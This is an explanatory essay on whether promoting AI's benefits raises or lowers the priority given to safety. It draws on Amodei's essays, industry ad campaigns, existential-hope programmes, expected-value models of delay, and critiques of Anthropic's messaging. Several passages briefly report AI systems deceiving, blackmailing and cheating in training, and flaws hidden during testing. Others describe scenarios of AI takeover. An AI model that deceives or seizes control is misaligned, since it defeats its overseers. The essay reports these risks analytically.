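# Does publicizing AI's benefits help or harm the priority given to safety?

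## What the dispute is about

Companies, governments and advocacy groups publicize the good that artificial intelligence (AI) could do, from curing cancer to tutoring every child. Many of those publicizing these benefits also warn that AI could do terrible harm, including causing human extinction. AI developers, safety advocates and their critics disagree about whether this publicity makes people and institutions try harder to prevent the harm, makes them relax, or matters less than the warnings do.

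Two essays by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, show the contrast. *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, predicted that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. Most cancer would disappear and the human lifespan might double, "if everything goes right". *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in 2026, was about how things could go wrong. It asked readers to picture the same AI as a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to act ten times as fast as the rest of the world. Amodei wrote that if that country chose to take over the world, it would have a fairly good chance of succeeding. He did not think this inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but he called it a real risk.

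Amodei defines *powerful AI* as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a remote worker can do on a computer, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He used this definition in both essays, so the same kind of system could cure cancer or escape control.

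*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. This is difficult because developers train these systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line. Amodei compares training to growing something, and lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours researchers have already seen. A flaw may also stay hidden during testing and appear later. The medical predictions depend on alignment because an AI that can direct laboratories, order materials and give people instructions can do so whatever its goals are. Amodei acknowledges this briefly in the 2024 essay, where he writes that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks".

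An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss would include a world in which people survive but can never take back control from AI systems, or from a dictator who owns them. Much of what people fear from AI is far less severe. Amodei's list of dangers includes mass unemployment and terrorists who use AI as a weapon. A message that makes people worry about one of these dangers may not change their view of the others.

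### Four meanings of safety priority

*Safety priority* means how much concern, political support, money and skilled work go to preventing harm from AI, relative to other aims. It covers four things that people often treat as one:

- public concern, or how worried people are and about what;
- support for specific rules, such as compulsory outside testing or a ban on some kinds of AI;
- decisions by governments, including laws, budgets and enforcement;
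- the money and skilled work that companies, governments and donors put into safety.

Any of these can rise while another falls. Concern is already high in the United States. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser compares five surveys and reports that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, while 9% are more excited than concerned. Yet Amodei wrote the same year that AI's opportunity, not its risk, was driving many political decisions. Concern also doesn't always lead to support for a particular rule. In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, mostly because of the environment and quality of life. Someone who objects to a data center for those reasons may have no opinion about alignment.

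Priority is defined relative to other aims, so a company can do more safety work than before and still give safety a lower priority. For example, it might double its safety staff while the rest of its workforce grows fivefold.

A study that asks people how worried they feel after reading an article measures only public concern. It doesn't measure whether the worry lasts, whether it turns into support for a law, whether the law passes, or whether anyone then does better safety research. Evidence on each of these is harder to get.

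### Three kinds of upside message

An *upside message* is any public statement whose main content is the benefits AI could bring. The word "main" is needed because most warnings also mention benefits. For example, in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. In the announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (2025), the institute also wrote that AI tools could help human beings flourish and solve pressing problems. The announcement is still not an upside message, because its main content is the call for a prohibition.

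A *positive vision* is an upside message that describes a whole good future. A *conditional vision* is a positive vision that says this future will arrive only if people deal with stated risks. The best-known example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei opens by calling the risks the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future. The condition can be much less explicit. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. He acknowledges in the brackets that something other than technology has to go well, but he names no risk, and the phrase is easy to miss.

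Other visions don't state safety as a condition, but many of them state a different one. In a September 2025 blog post, which The Independent quoted, Altman wrote that "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer", which makes the cure depend on electricity and chips. The White House declared in *America's AI Action Plan* that winning a race for global dominance in AI "will usher in a new era of human flourishing", which makes victory the condition. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is harder to classify. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he grants that the challenges of superintelligence will probably be greater than any in living memory, and he calls a balance of power the foundation of safety. But when he sums up Meta's plans for personal agents, tutors and tools of invention, he writes that abundance will follow "if these efforts succeed",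 which makes it depend on the success of Meta's products.

The kind of vision a person publishes for AI is a poor guide to what he wants done. Yank-Jacobs reports in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (2026) that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for "pacing" AI development in September 2026, while Zuckerberg did not. The year before, Altman had tied a cure for cancer to gigawatts of computing power.

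Headlines also leave out the conditions attached to predictions about AI's benefits. In November 2026 Anthropic released a video for investors ahead of its initial public offering (IPO). In it, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, and added that society would trust the company "that gets the risks right". TechSpot, a technology site, ran the headline *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), the rest of which added Alzheimer's and a ten-year deadline. Two months earlier Fox Business had published Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026). Neither headline includes a condition, and many people will have seen only the headlines.

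The remaining kind is paid promotion, in which an organization buys advertising or pays speakers to spread good news about AI, usually with a political aim. The largest American example is Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The group planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising within months, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Its organizers promised to "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates" and to press for federal regulation in place of state laws. By August 2026 it had about $50 million and was starting a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It has reportedly also paid social media influencers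 to promote American AI and to describe China's progress as a threat, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* (2026).

These campaigns are poor evidence about the effect of praise for AI alone. A viewer who sees an advertisement that combines new jobs with an argument against state laws or a warning about China may change her mind about regulation because of the argument or the warning. Some paid promotion is milder. TechNet, an association of technology executives, announced in *AI for America is a $25 million initiative* that its first advertisement would show AI solving great problems and also stress responsible development. On the other side, Public First Action, an AI watchdog group, set aside $15 million to raise support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, as Baeza Garcia reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action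 launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026).

### Honesty and effect

Arguments about publicizing AI's benefits often confuse whether the message is honest and complete with how it affects the people who hear it.

Reactions to Amodei's promise about disease have concerned its accuracy, whether it conceals another aim, and its effect on the public. Constantin reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026) that Karl Lauterbach, a German politician and physician, and other doctors called the timeline impossible. In *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres accused Amodei of talking about curing diseases to hide a more radical aim of replacing humanity with "posthuman" successors. Torres quotes the condition Amodei attached, "if we do this right", but still finds the promise misleading. The blogger Manton Reece, in *Disease relics* (2026), called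 the passage the most compelling justification for Anthropic's approach so far, but doubted that it would win trust, because too much gloom would leave users unwilling to trust any AI company.

Accepting one of these three objections does not decide whether the others are right. If the doctors are right, the promise is false, but it might still lead thousands of young scientists into safety research. Even if every sentence in a vision is true, readers might come away thinking that somebody has the dangers under control. Reece's worry also concerns trust in companies, which is not one of the four parts of safety priority and could conflict with them, because people who trust no AI company may want stricter laws.

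Judging a message's honesty and judging its effect require different evidence. To judge honesty, one compares the message with the facts and with what the speaker believes. To judge effect, one compares people who received the message with similar people who did not, and the result depends a lot on what the second group received instead. A vision of AI's benefits might do more for safety than silence but less than a sober warning. Defenders and critics of such visions often have different alternatives in mind, so their claims can both be true.

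### The three positions and where they part

Supporters of positive visions argue that people need something to fight for as well as something to fear, and that picturing a good future shows them what they would lose through carelessness. Critics reply that such visions assume success at alignment, the hardest problem, and make AI's benefits more tempting, which reduces public and political urgency about safety. Others blame warnings, which they say alienate the public and provoke a backlash against safety itself.

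A person can hold more than one of these views. Amodei defends positive visions and also thinks that sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable and polarized the issue, though he later wrote a long warning himself. Zuckerberg goes further, complaining that many AI developers' talk is "so filled with doom".

Much of the disagreement is about whether praising AI makes people see it as less risky. Logic alone can't settle this, because a reader who believes that AI will soon cure cancer may conclude that it is very powerful and therefore dangerous, or may simply feel good about AI and judge everything about it more favorably, including its safety. The case against publicizing AI's benefits depends on the second reaction outweighing the first, at least among the general public.

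The case for publicizing visions of AI's benefits requires both that they do no harm and that the hope they inspire moves people to act. But that hope could just as easily persuade people that others will ensure a good outcome.

The dispute also depends on whether public opinion affects policy. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, counts over $180 million in contributions from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, and argues that such sums drown out the public's concerns. The total shows that donors are trying to influence policy, but not whether they succeed. The donors also seem to think voters matter, since groups like Build American AI spend much of their money trying to persuade them. If the Campaign Legal Center is right, messages to the public matter less than proponents of all three positions assume.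 That would weaken the critics' argument about the prize least, because it applies directly to the officials and investors who make the decisions.

The effect may also depend on the wording and the speaker. Amodei made his forecast about disease in an essay, and two years later made a similar one to prospective investors. A doctor with nothing to sell could make the same forecast, with or without the clause about getting the risks right. If such differences can reverse the effect, publicizing AI's benefits has no single effect on safety, and the defenders and the critics could each be right about different messages.

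## The case that a positive vision helps safety

Defenders of positive visions argue that a good future is a reason to be careful. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives this as one of his main reasons for focusing on AI's risks. By this reasoning, anyone who wants cancer cured should want AI to be safe, because a catastrophe would prevent the cure.

Amodei also argues that fear motivates people but "we need hope as well", and that a plan that only responds to dangers gives people nothing to fight for. He thinks the goal of a *positive-sum* future, in which everyone ends up better off, can rally people to stop squabbling and face the dangers together.

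These claims need different kinds of support. The claim that a catastrophe would destroy the benefits is true almost by definition. Whether hope makes people work on safety is a question for psychology, and whether a shared goal brings rivals together depends on what they want and how much they trust each other. Amodei cites no studies on either of the last two claims.

He does ask his readers for effort, mostly on poverty and government. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace, because it makes propaganda and surveillance easier, so people who want AI to protect individual rights will have to fight for it. In his "dream scenario" for poor countries, their economies grow by 20% a year, but he warns that this won't happen by default. He is much more confident about medicine once powerful AI exists, so someone who reads only his medical predictions may see no need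 to act. Critics also charge that he assumes alignment throughout.

Looking back in 2026, Amodei wrote that he had wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for". He thought both safety advocates and accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, had failed to do this. Some readers agreed that this had been missing. *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says most people who warn about AI pay only lip service to its benefits and credits Amodei with trying to fill the gap, but it also calls society's obsession with AI's risks unhealthy. Losey, in *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, called Amodei's essay a breath of fresh air while almost everyone else was panicking. So people who were tired of warnings listened to Amodei, but neither response shows that he made them care more about safety,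 and relief could make them care less.

Another argument for hope is that fear can stop people from acting at all. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an overview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives as one reason to write positive visions that thinking too much about catastrophe paralyzes some people, while a clear aim keeps them engaged. The experience of the scientist Michael Nielsen partly fits this argument. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) describes a personal crisis in which he doubted whether he should work on science at all and considered becoming an anti-AI activist. He ended up asking how civilization can gain the benefits of science while also supplying enough safety to flourish. But worry led him to work on the problem, so his case supports fear as a motive at least as well as it supports hope.

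### Why Amodei usually talks about risks

In the same essay, Amodei gives four reasons why he had said little about AI's benefits before and expects to keep talking mostly about risks.

- **Leverage.** Market forces will deliver the basic technology and many of its benefits anyway, unless the risks derail everything. The risks are not predetermined, so what people do about them can make a large difference.
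- **Propaganda.** An AI company that talks about amazing benefits can look like a propagandist, or as if it wants to distract people from the harms. Amodei also thinks it is bad for a person's soul to spend too much time "talking your book", an investor's phrase for promoting what one already owns.
- **Grandiosity.** He dislikes it when company leaders and public figures in AI risk talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He considers it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world alone, or to treat practical technical goals as religious ones.
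- **Science fiction.** People who discuss radical AI futures often bring in uploaded minds and space exploration. Amodei thinks this makes others take the claims less seriously, and carries in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

The point about leverage makes his own essay harder to justify. If most of the benefits will arrive without promotion, promoting them is worthwhile mainly if it helps people deal with the risks. Describing a cure does little to speed its arrival, so the case for a positive vision rests on his claims about motivation and cooperation.

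Amodei's worry about propaganda is a good reason for a chief executive to hold back, but a weak one for a charity or a philosopher with nothing to sell. It also applies to his video for investors in November 2026. His long essays that year mostly kept to his original plan. Besides *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote one that used his company's Claude Mythos Preview model as evidence of serious cybersecurity risks and warned that biological risks might follow.

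### Existential hope

Researchers outside the AI companies had been working on related ideas for years. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. They called the opposite an *existential eucatastrophe*, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. An existential eucatastrophe is an event after which there is much more expected value than before, and *existential hope* is the chance of such an event.

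Their main example is a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. Suppose, for illustration, that a flourishing future is worth 100 and initially has a 50% chance of happening, for an expected value of 50. If the regime cuts that chance to 5%, the expected value falls to 5, and this drop is an existential catastrophe even though humanity survives. If people later escape and the chance returns to 50%, the escape is a eucatastrophe.

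By this definition, solving alignment would be a eucatastrophe only if failure had been likely. Raising the chance of success from 20% to 100% multiplies the expected value by five, while raising it from 90% adds only about a ninth. The concept therefore fits best when the outlook is bad, so using it doesn't require optimism.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that a name for such events may help people choose what to pursue, because it is easier to think about an event than a non-event. A wonderful future that never arrives is hard to recognize as a loss. They do not claim that hope motivates people. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, later took up the idea as the natural inverse of existential catastrophe and discussed how useful it would be in practice.

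Advocacy groups added the claims about motivation. In its podcast episode *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond*, the Future of Life Institute hoped listeners would feel motivated "not just to prevent catastrophe, but to facilitate greatness". The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit founded in 1986 to advance science and technology, runs a programme called Existential Hope. According to the institute's *Existential Hope*, the programme aims to "empower coordination towards flourishing futures" and supports seven early-career scientists and entrepreneurs each year. The institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast* describes a different task, mapping the futures worth aiming for and the breakthroughs needed to reach them. In *elteerkers's Quick takes*, the forum user elteerkers recommended a free online course on imagining hopeful futures with AI as a resource for outreach and teaching. The course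 includes a guest lecture on existential risk.

Foresight thus claims that visions coordinate people and set a target, and it uses them to recruit. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed a recommended grant of $485,000 to expand the programme (*Foresight Institute*, 2026). The funder had called for a prohibition on superintelligence less than a year earlier, so it evidently thinks hopeful visions and strict limits are compatible. Fellowships and podcasts show how much activity there is, but to tell whether the programme helps safety, we would need to know what its fellows and listeners went on to do and whether they would have done it anyway.

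### Worldbuilding

*Worldbuilding* means inventing a detailed and consistent fictional world, usually as the setting for stories. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute offered prizes worth up to $100,000 for worlds that were both plausible and desirable. Each world had to be set in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. It also had to be free of major wars and other global catastrophes. Entrants wrote a timeline from 2022 onward and two short stories, and made a piece of art, music or video. The institute's *Worldbuilding competition* lists 352 participants in 144 teams from 44 countries.

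Each team also had to explain, in under 250 words, how its world had avoided arms races and kept AGI safe and controlled. This requirement to address safety made the contest unusual among positive visions.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* lists four goals: to get people thinking more positively about the future, find policy ideas, meet new collaborators and improve the institute's messaging. According to the announcement, several of the institute's policy initiatives began at an earlier worldbuilding event in 2019. The announcement doesn't name these initiatives, but this is still more direct evidence than the other groups offer that imagining a good future can lead to policy work.

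The institute's reasoning about messaging is less clearly good for safety. It feared that vivid depictions of disaster make people react to a bad outcome regardless of its probability and turn against a technology altogether. Telling people that solutions exist doesn't help enough, because it gives them no reason to tolerate any risk, whereas describing the benefits does. But people who have a reason to tolerate some risk may also be less likely to support strict rules, including the prohibition that the institute called for three years later.

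Critics in the comments on the announcement raised a different problem. One compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. Writers would imagine a slow-spreading virus and unusually effective vaccines. A government that planned around those stories would plan badly. Contestants could likewise describe a good 2045 by assuming that alignment was easy. The commenter called this playing on "easy mode" and wanted stories in which success comes from difficult actions rather than lucky facts. An organizer agreed that success through people's own efforts was the interesting part.

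A finalist who replied to the critics in the Future of Life Institute thread admitted that their story made the spread of better institutions look effortless, but hoped it would inspire the effort that real reform needs. The finalist also thought that many contestants didn't realize alignment was difficult. If that impression is right, even people who had to write about keeping AI safe could imagine a good future without learning about the obstacles to it.

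### A target without a blueprint

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks it is dangerous to lack a positive vision of the future. He told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that our vision of a good society in which humans live with trillions of AI beings is "just a void". In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, he argues that without a positive vision, markets and rivalry between states will decide the outcome, and that there is little reason to expect a good one.

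MacAskill proposes *viatopia*, a stage at which society is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He compares it to a lost traveler who climbs to higher ground before choosing a direction. He doesn't propose a utopia, because past utopias usually look terrible to later generations. He also rejects solving the most urgent problems one at a time, because when many huge problems arrive together, people need some way to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure disease or slow it down to gain security.

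MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, the ability to avoid war, open options and very low levels of catastrophic risk. Anyone who wants a viatopia in this sense therefore wants safety too, whereas a person can want cancer cured without thinking about alignment. But the vision is abstract, and "open options" is unlikely to inspire many people the way a cure for Alzheimer's might. Amodei filled his essay with specifics because he thought a concrete vision would do more for the discussion than a hedged one.

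A positive vision can also draw effort away from preventing disaster. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, argues that people who want to help the long-term future should give more attention to how good it will be. The *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports that raising the value of the future, given survival, from 10% to 12.5% of the best possible would be as good as removing all risk to humanity's survival. The comparison holds if the chance of survival is 80%, since 0.8 × 12.5% and 1 × 10% both equal 10%. MacAskill grants that it is far less clear how much people can do to improve the future this way, and he considers this the strongest argument against his view.

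Whether work on improving the future would lower the priority given to safety depends on the work. Stopping a dictator from gaining permanent control of the world improves the future and also prevents an existential catastrophe. Other improvements might have little to do with preventing harm, and work on them would draw on the same few people that alignment research needs.

Positive visions also tend to describe a good future without explaining how people get there. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* identifies this as a common failing and notes that they skip the dangerous period when AI is advancing quickly and nobody has settled who will control it. Most decisions about safety fall in that period. A legislator can't work out which tests to require in 2027 just from knowing that the world of 2045 should have low catastrophic risk.

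### Can a shared prize bring rivals together?

The argument for cooperation is that AI could make everyone so rich that fighting over shares is no longer worthwhile. Suppose a country can make good use of 10 units of wealth and gets little from anything beyond that. If the world has 12 units, taking everything instead of splitting it equally with a rival gains the country 4 useful units. If the world has 100, an equal split already gives it 50, so an attack would risk a great deal for almost no gain.

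The overview of positive visions lists what has to be true for this to work. Countries must care more about how much they have than about having more than their rivals. No country must have gained a decisive lead before the agreement is in place, and attacking a cooperative country must carry serious consequences. Leaders must believe in the coming abundance strongly enough to act on it now. The first condition doesn't hold for military superiority, because two rivals can't both have it, however rich they are. The prospect of a permanent settlement might also lead countries to compete harder for advantage before it takes effect.

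Amodei's plan for using AI's benefits is partly competitive. He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and blocking adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI for military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that support its strategy. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hopes even the coalition's adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the benefits.

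This plan uses the benefits to coordinate countries, but on the coalition's terms and only after the coalition has won a race. A government outside the coalition might see the offer as an ultimatum and race harder. "Scaling quickly" could also leave less time for safety work inside the coalition. Amodei acknowledges that the plan would be very difficult and would require wise decisions about how to balance incentives and pressure. The White House similarly promised human flourishing as a result of winning a race for dominance, so agreeing on the benefits isn't enough to make governments cooperate.

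### What a larger prize implies

Many defenders of positive visions also argue that the better the future could be, the more there is to lose, and the more sense it makes to protect it. Simple arithmetic can test this argument. The numbers below are invented for illustration unless they have a named source.

Suppose a good outcome is worth *V*, a catastrophe is worth nothing, and safety work costing *K* lowers the probability of catastrophe by *d*. The work is worth doing when *dV* > *K*. If *V* is 100 and *d* is 0.02, or two percentage points, the work is worth any cost up to 2. If a persuasive essay convinces a government that *V* is 300, the government can justify spending up to 6 on the same work. In this model, defenders of a positive vision are right that a more valuable outcome justifies a bigger safety budget.

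But a larger prize raises the value of speed and of safety work in the same proportion. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and a faster computer would prevent a delay that would lose 1% of the value of the good outcome. With *V* at 100, the computer is worth 0.9 × 0.01 × 100, or 0.9, and the safety work is worth 2. Raising *V* to 300 triples both, to 2.7 and 6. A larger prize is therefore a reason to move money into AI safety from roads or schools, but not from faster AI development.

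Delay needs a comparison of its own. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers launch a powerful AI now, so that launching has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*V*. Waiting lowers the risk by *d* but loses a share *c* of the value, so it is worth (1 − *p* + *d*)(1 − *c*)*V*. Both expressions contain *V*, which cancels when one compares them. Waiting is better whenever (1 − *p* + *d*)(1 − *c*) is greater than 1 − *p*, however large the prize is. With *p* = 0.10, *d* = 0.02 and *V* = 100, the results are:

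| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.90 × 100 | 90.00 |
| Wait, losing 1% of the value | 0.92 × 0.99 × 100 | 91.08 |
| Wait, losing 4% of the value | 0.92 × 0.96 × 100 | 88.32 |

Waiting is the better choice if it loses less than about 2.2% of the value, so it is worth doing at a 1% loss but not at 4%. Multiplying *V* by a thousand would change every number in the last column, but it would not change any of the decisions.

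The share lost by waiting is therefore what matters, and it depends on why the future is valuable. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered a future in which people settle the galaxies around our own. Even with only ten billion people around each star, every second of delay would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a year's delay loses only about a billionth of the total. On his figures, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

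The result changes if only the people alive today matter. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If *c* is the share of people who die before the benefits arrive, a two-percentage-point reduction in risk justifies waiting a little under three years. Someone who promotes AI by promising to cure the sick is describing a benefit that shrinks quickly with delay, unlike a flourishing civilization lasting a billion years, which would lose almost none of its value.

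The arithmetic so far leaves out *W*, the value of the present world, which people keep if nobody launches a powerful AI. Launching now is better than never launching when (1 − *p*)*V* > *W*, so a larger prize makes a higher risk acceptable. In Bostrom's example, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 years by stopping aging. Launching it would then increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. If it raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. These figures consider only average lifespan, and Bostrom also presents more complicated models.

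Counting the value of present life can also make the decision about delay depend on *V*. Suppose that waiting loses 4% of the value, as in the last row of the table, but that people enjoy 2 units of ordinary life in the meantime. When *V* is 100, waiting is worth 90.32 and launching 90, so they should wait. When *V* is 200, waiting is worth 178.64 and launching 180, so the more attractive future means they should launch. Once the 2 units are tiny compared with *V*, making *V* larger doesn't change the decision. Bostrom finds the same in his fuller model, where assuming that life after superintelligence is 1,000 or 10,000 times better than life now makes little difference compared with assuming more modest improvements.

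In Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He suggests moving quickly to the point where AGI is possible and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this an argument for accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. In a preface, Bostrom cautions that he left out the impersonal perspective, which counts all the future generations who might live, and that the best timing overall would depend on other factors.

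All of these calculations also assume a single decision-maker who weighs everyone's interests and knows how much safer a delay would make things. But if one company pauses, a less careful rival may launch first. The people deciding may also stand to gain more than others. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. If so, making AI safer may not always lower existential risk, because it could persuade such actors to launch sooner.

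## The case that it weakens urgency

Critics make four arguments that positive visions of AI reduce the urgency of making it safe. They say that AI companies advertise the benefits while keeping quiet about the worst dangers, that visions of success lead readers to expect success, that greater benefits are harder to resist, and that rivals who hear about the benefits will race to achieve them first. The first argument is mainly about honesty, while the others mostly predict what people will do and could be right even if the visions are accurate.

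### Silence about extinction

*Machines of Loving Grace* drew criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI write. In the thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter accused Amodei of choosing to share the beliefs that would be most helpful "in building a positive narrative", rather than those that would best help an average person understand AI.

The commenter had searched Anthropic's and Amodei's websites and found neither "extinction" nor "disempowerment" on either. "Existential" and "existentially" appeared three times in total, including once in a description of another organization's work and once in a label in a paper. Anthropic usually wrote about "catastrophic" risks, a word that for most readers also covers harms far smaller than extinction, such as $100 million in damage. OpenAI, by contrast, mentioned human extinction in the second paragraph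 of a page about its alignment project. The commenter believed that a much broader audience could understand Amodei's essay on health, poverty and peace than anything Anthropic had published about extinction.

The commenter thought Amodei probably did believe AI could cause extinction, which would mean that a company worth over $10 billion was filtering what it told the public about its own product. If he didn't believe it, in the commenter's view, he had betrayed employees who joined Anthropic because they trusted that he did.

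Someone replied that Amodei had called existential risk a serious possibility in written testimony to Congress in 2023, and had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. So he hadn't hidden his view. But few people read congressional testimony, and the complaint was about what Anthropic had written for a wide audience. The commenter also admitted not having listened to any of Amodei's podcast interviews, where he might have spoken more plainly.

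Another participant in the LessWrong thread gave Amodei credit for thinking about good outcomes at all, calling positive stories about AI "a seriously undersupplied public good". This answers the claim about effect better than the one about honesty. People's beliefs about AI depend on everything they read, so an essay about benefits could correct the beliefs of someone who has seen only warnings but distort those of someone who has seen only advertisements.

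The word search is fair evidence that Anthropic's public writing was lopsided in 2024. Showing that the writing misled people would require asking those who had and hadn't read the essay how likely they think extinction is. It would be even more useful to ask how likely they think Amodei considers it, since the commenter thought people were getting Amodei's beliefs wrong.

### Amodei's later essay on the risks

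The commenter sarcastically dismissed the idea that Amodei was just "getting to things out of order" and would soon write an equally thorough and readable account of the existential threats. Fifteen months later, Amodei wrote such an account, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a 38-page sequel to the 2024 essay. He shared it with Axios in advance, so he evidently wanted people to notice it.

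Amodei wrote that he was trying "to jolt people awake", and complained that many American policymakers seemed to see nothing to worry about. He also suggested that an AI might decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals, or because it has concluded that it is playing a video game in which the goal is to defeat all other players. Or it might learn to rebel from the many science-fiction stories about rebellious machines in its training data. He thought there was reason to worry even if none of these scenarios was right, because AI systems were becoming more intelligent and independent while remaining hard to control.

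Since Amodei's later essay, critics can no longer say that he has published nothing about the dangers comparable to his 2024 essay on the benefits. But the 2024 essay may have done harm in the meantime, and the later one can't have corrected the impressions of people who read only the first. Amodei said that he had always tried to tell the truth about humanity's situation, but was now doing so "more explicitly and with greater urgency".

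In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Amodei's new essay was good in many ways, especially for readers who know the basics and will listen because of who Amodei is. He compared it favorably with Altman's writing. But he found important things missing, starting with blunt language. Amodei discusses the danger of AI seizing control under the heading "autonomy risks". Mowshowitz thought this sounded "very nice and civilized", and that people who would rather not hear about AI takeover, or about everyone dying, could easily ignore it.

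Mowshowitz also thought Amodei was unfair to people who are more worried. Amodei wrote that the usual argument for disaster assumes an AI obsessed with a single narrow goal, whereas real AI systems are psychologically complex. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the pessimistic view. Yudkowsky says people use the example of an AI with one goal, such as making paperclips, only because it is easier to explain. He argues that a superintelligence with a hundred different goals would produce the same result, because power and resources help with almost any goal. If Yudkowsky is right, someone who learned about the pessimistic view only from Amodei would reject it for a bad reason.

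Another objection is that the burden of proof has shifted. Mowshowitz quotes Harlan Stewart, a critic of the AI companies, who compared Amodei's essay with a 2023 statement by Anthropic. The company said then that people should act as if alignment might be extremely hard unless they had enough evidence that it wasn't. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". When the evidence is unclear, the 2023 position leads to caution, while the 2026 position leads to carrying on with limited measures. Unclear evidence is quite likely, because an AI's flaws may not appear in testing.

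Stewart's comparison is imperfect because the 2023 statement was about what to assume, while the 2026 passage is mostly about when governments should impose stronger rules. Amodei thinks governments need more evidence because their rules also bind people who doubt the risks and might be right, and because regulations often backfire. But he said flatly that substantially slowing AI was untenable, and Mowshowitz complained that he didn't even propose building the capacity to slow it in case that became necessary.

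By 2026, critics were complaining less that Amodei was silent and more that he was too gentle. Some of his employees were blunter. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. But an employee's social media post probably doesn't reach the same people as a chief executive's essay.

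Whether gentle language weakens urgency is a separate question. Mowshowitz mentions a summary of Amodei's essay, viewed about 3 million times, that presented him as the reasonable man between two extremes. Some readers may have taken a long warning as a sign that moderate measures would be enough, but one popular post can't show how many did. To find out whether the wording matters, researchers would have to give people versions of the same passage that say either "autonomy risks" or "AI takeover" and compare which policies they support. Blunter words might also put people off, as Amodei fears.

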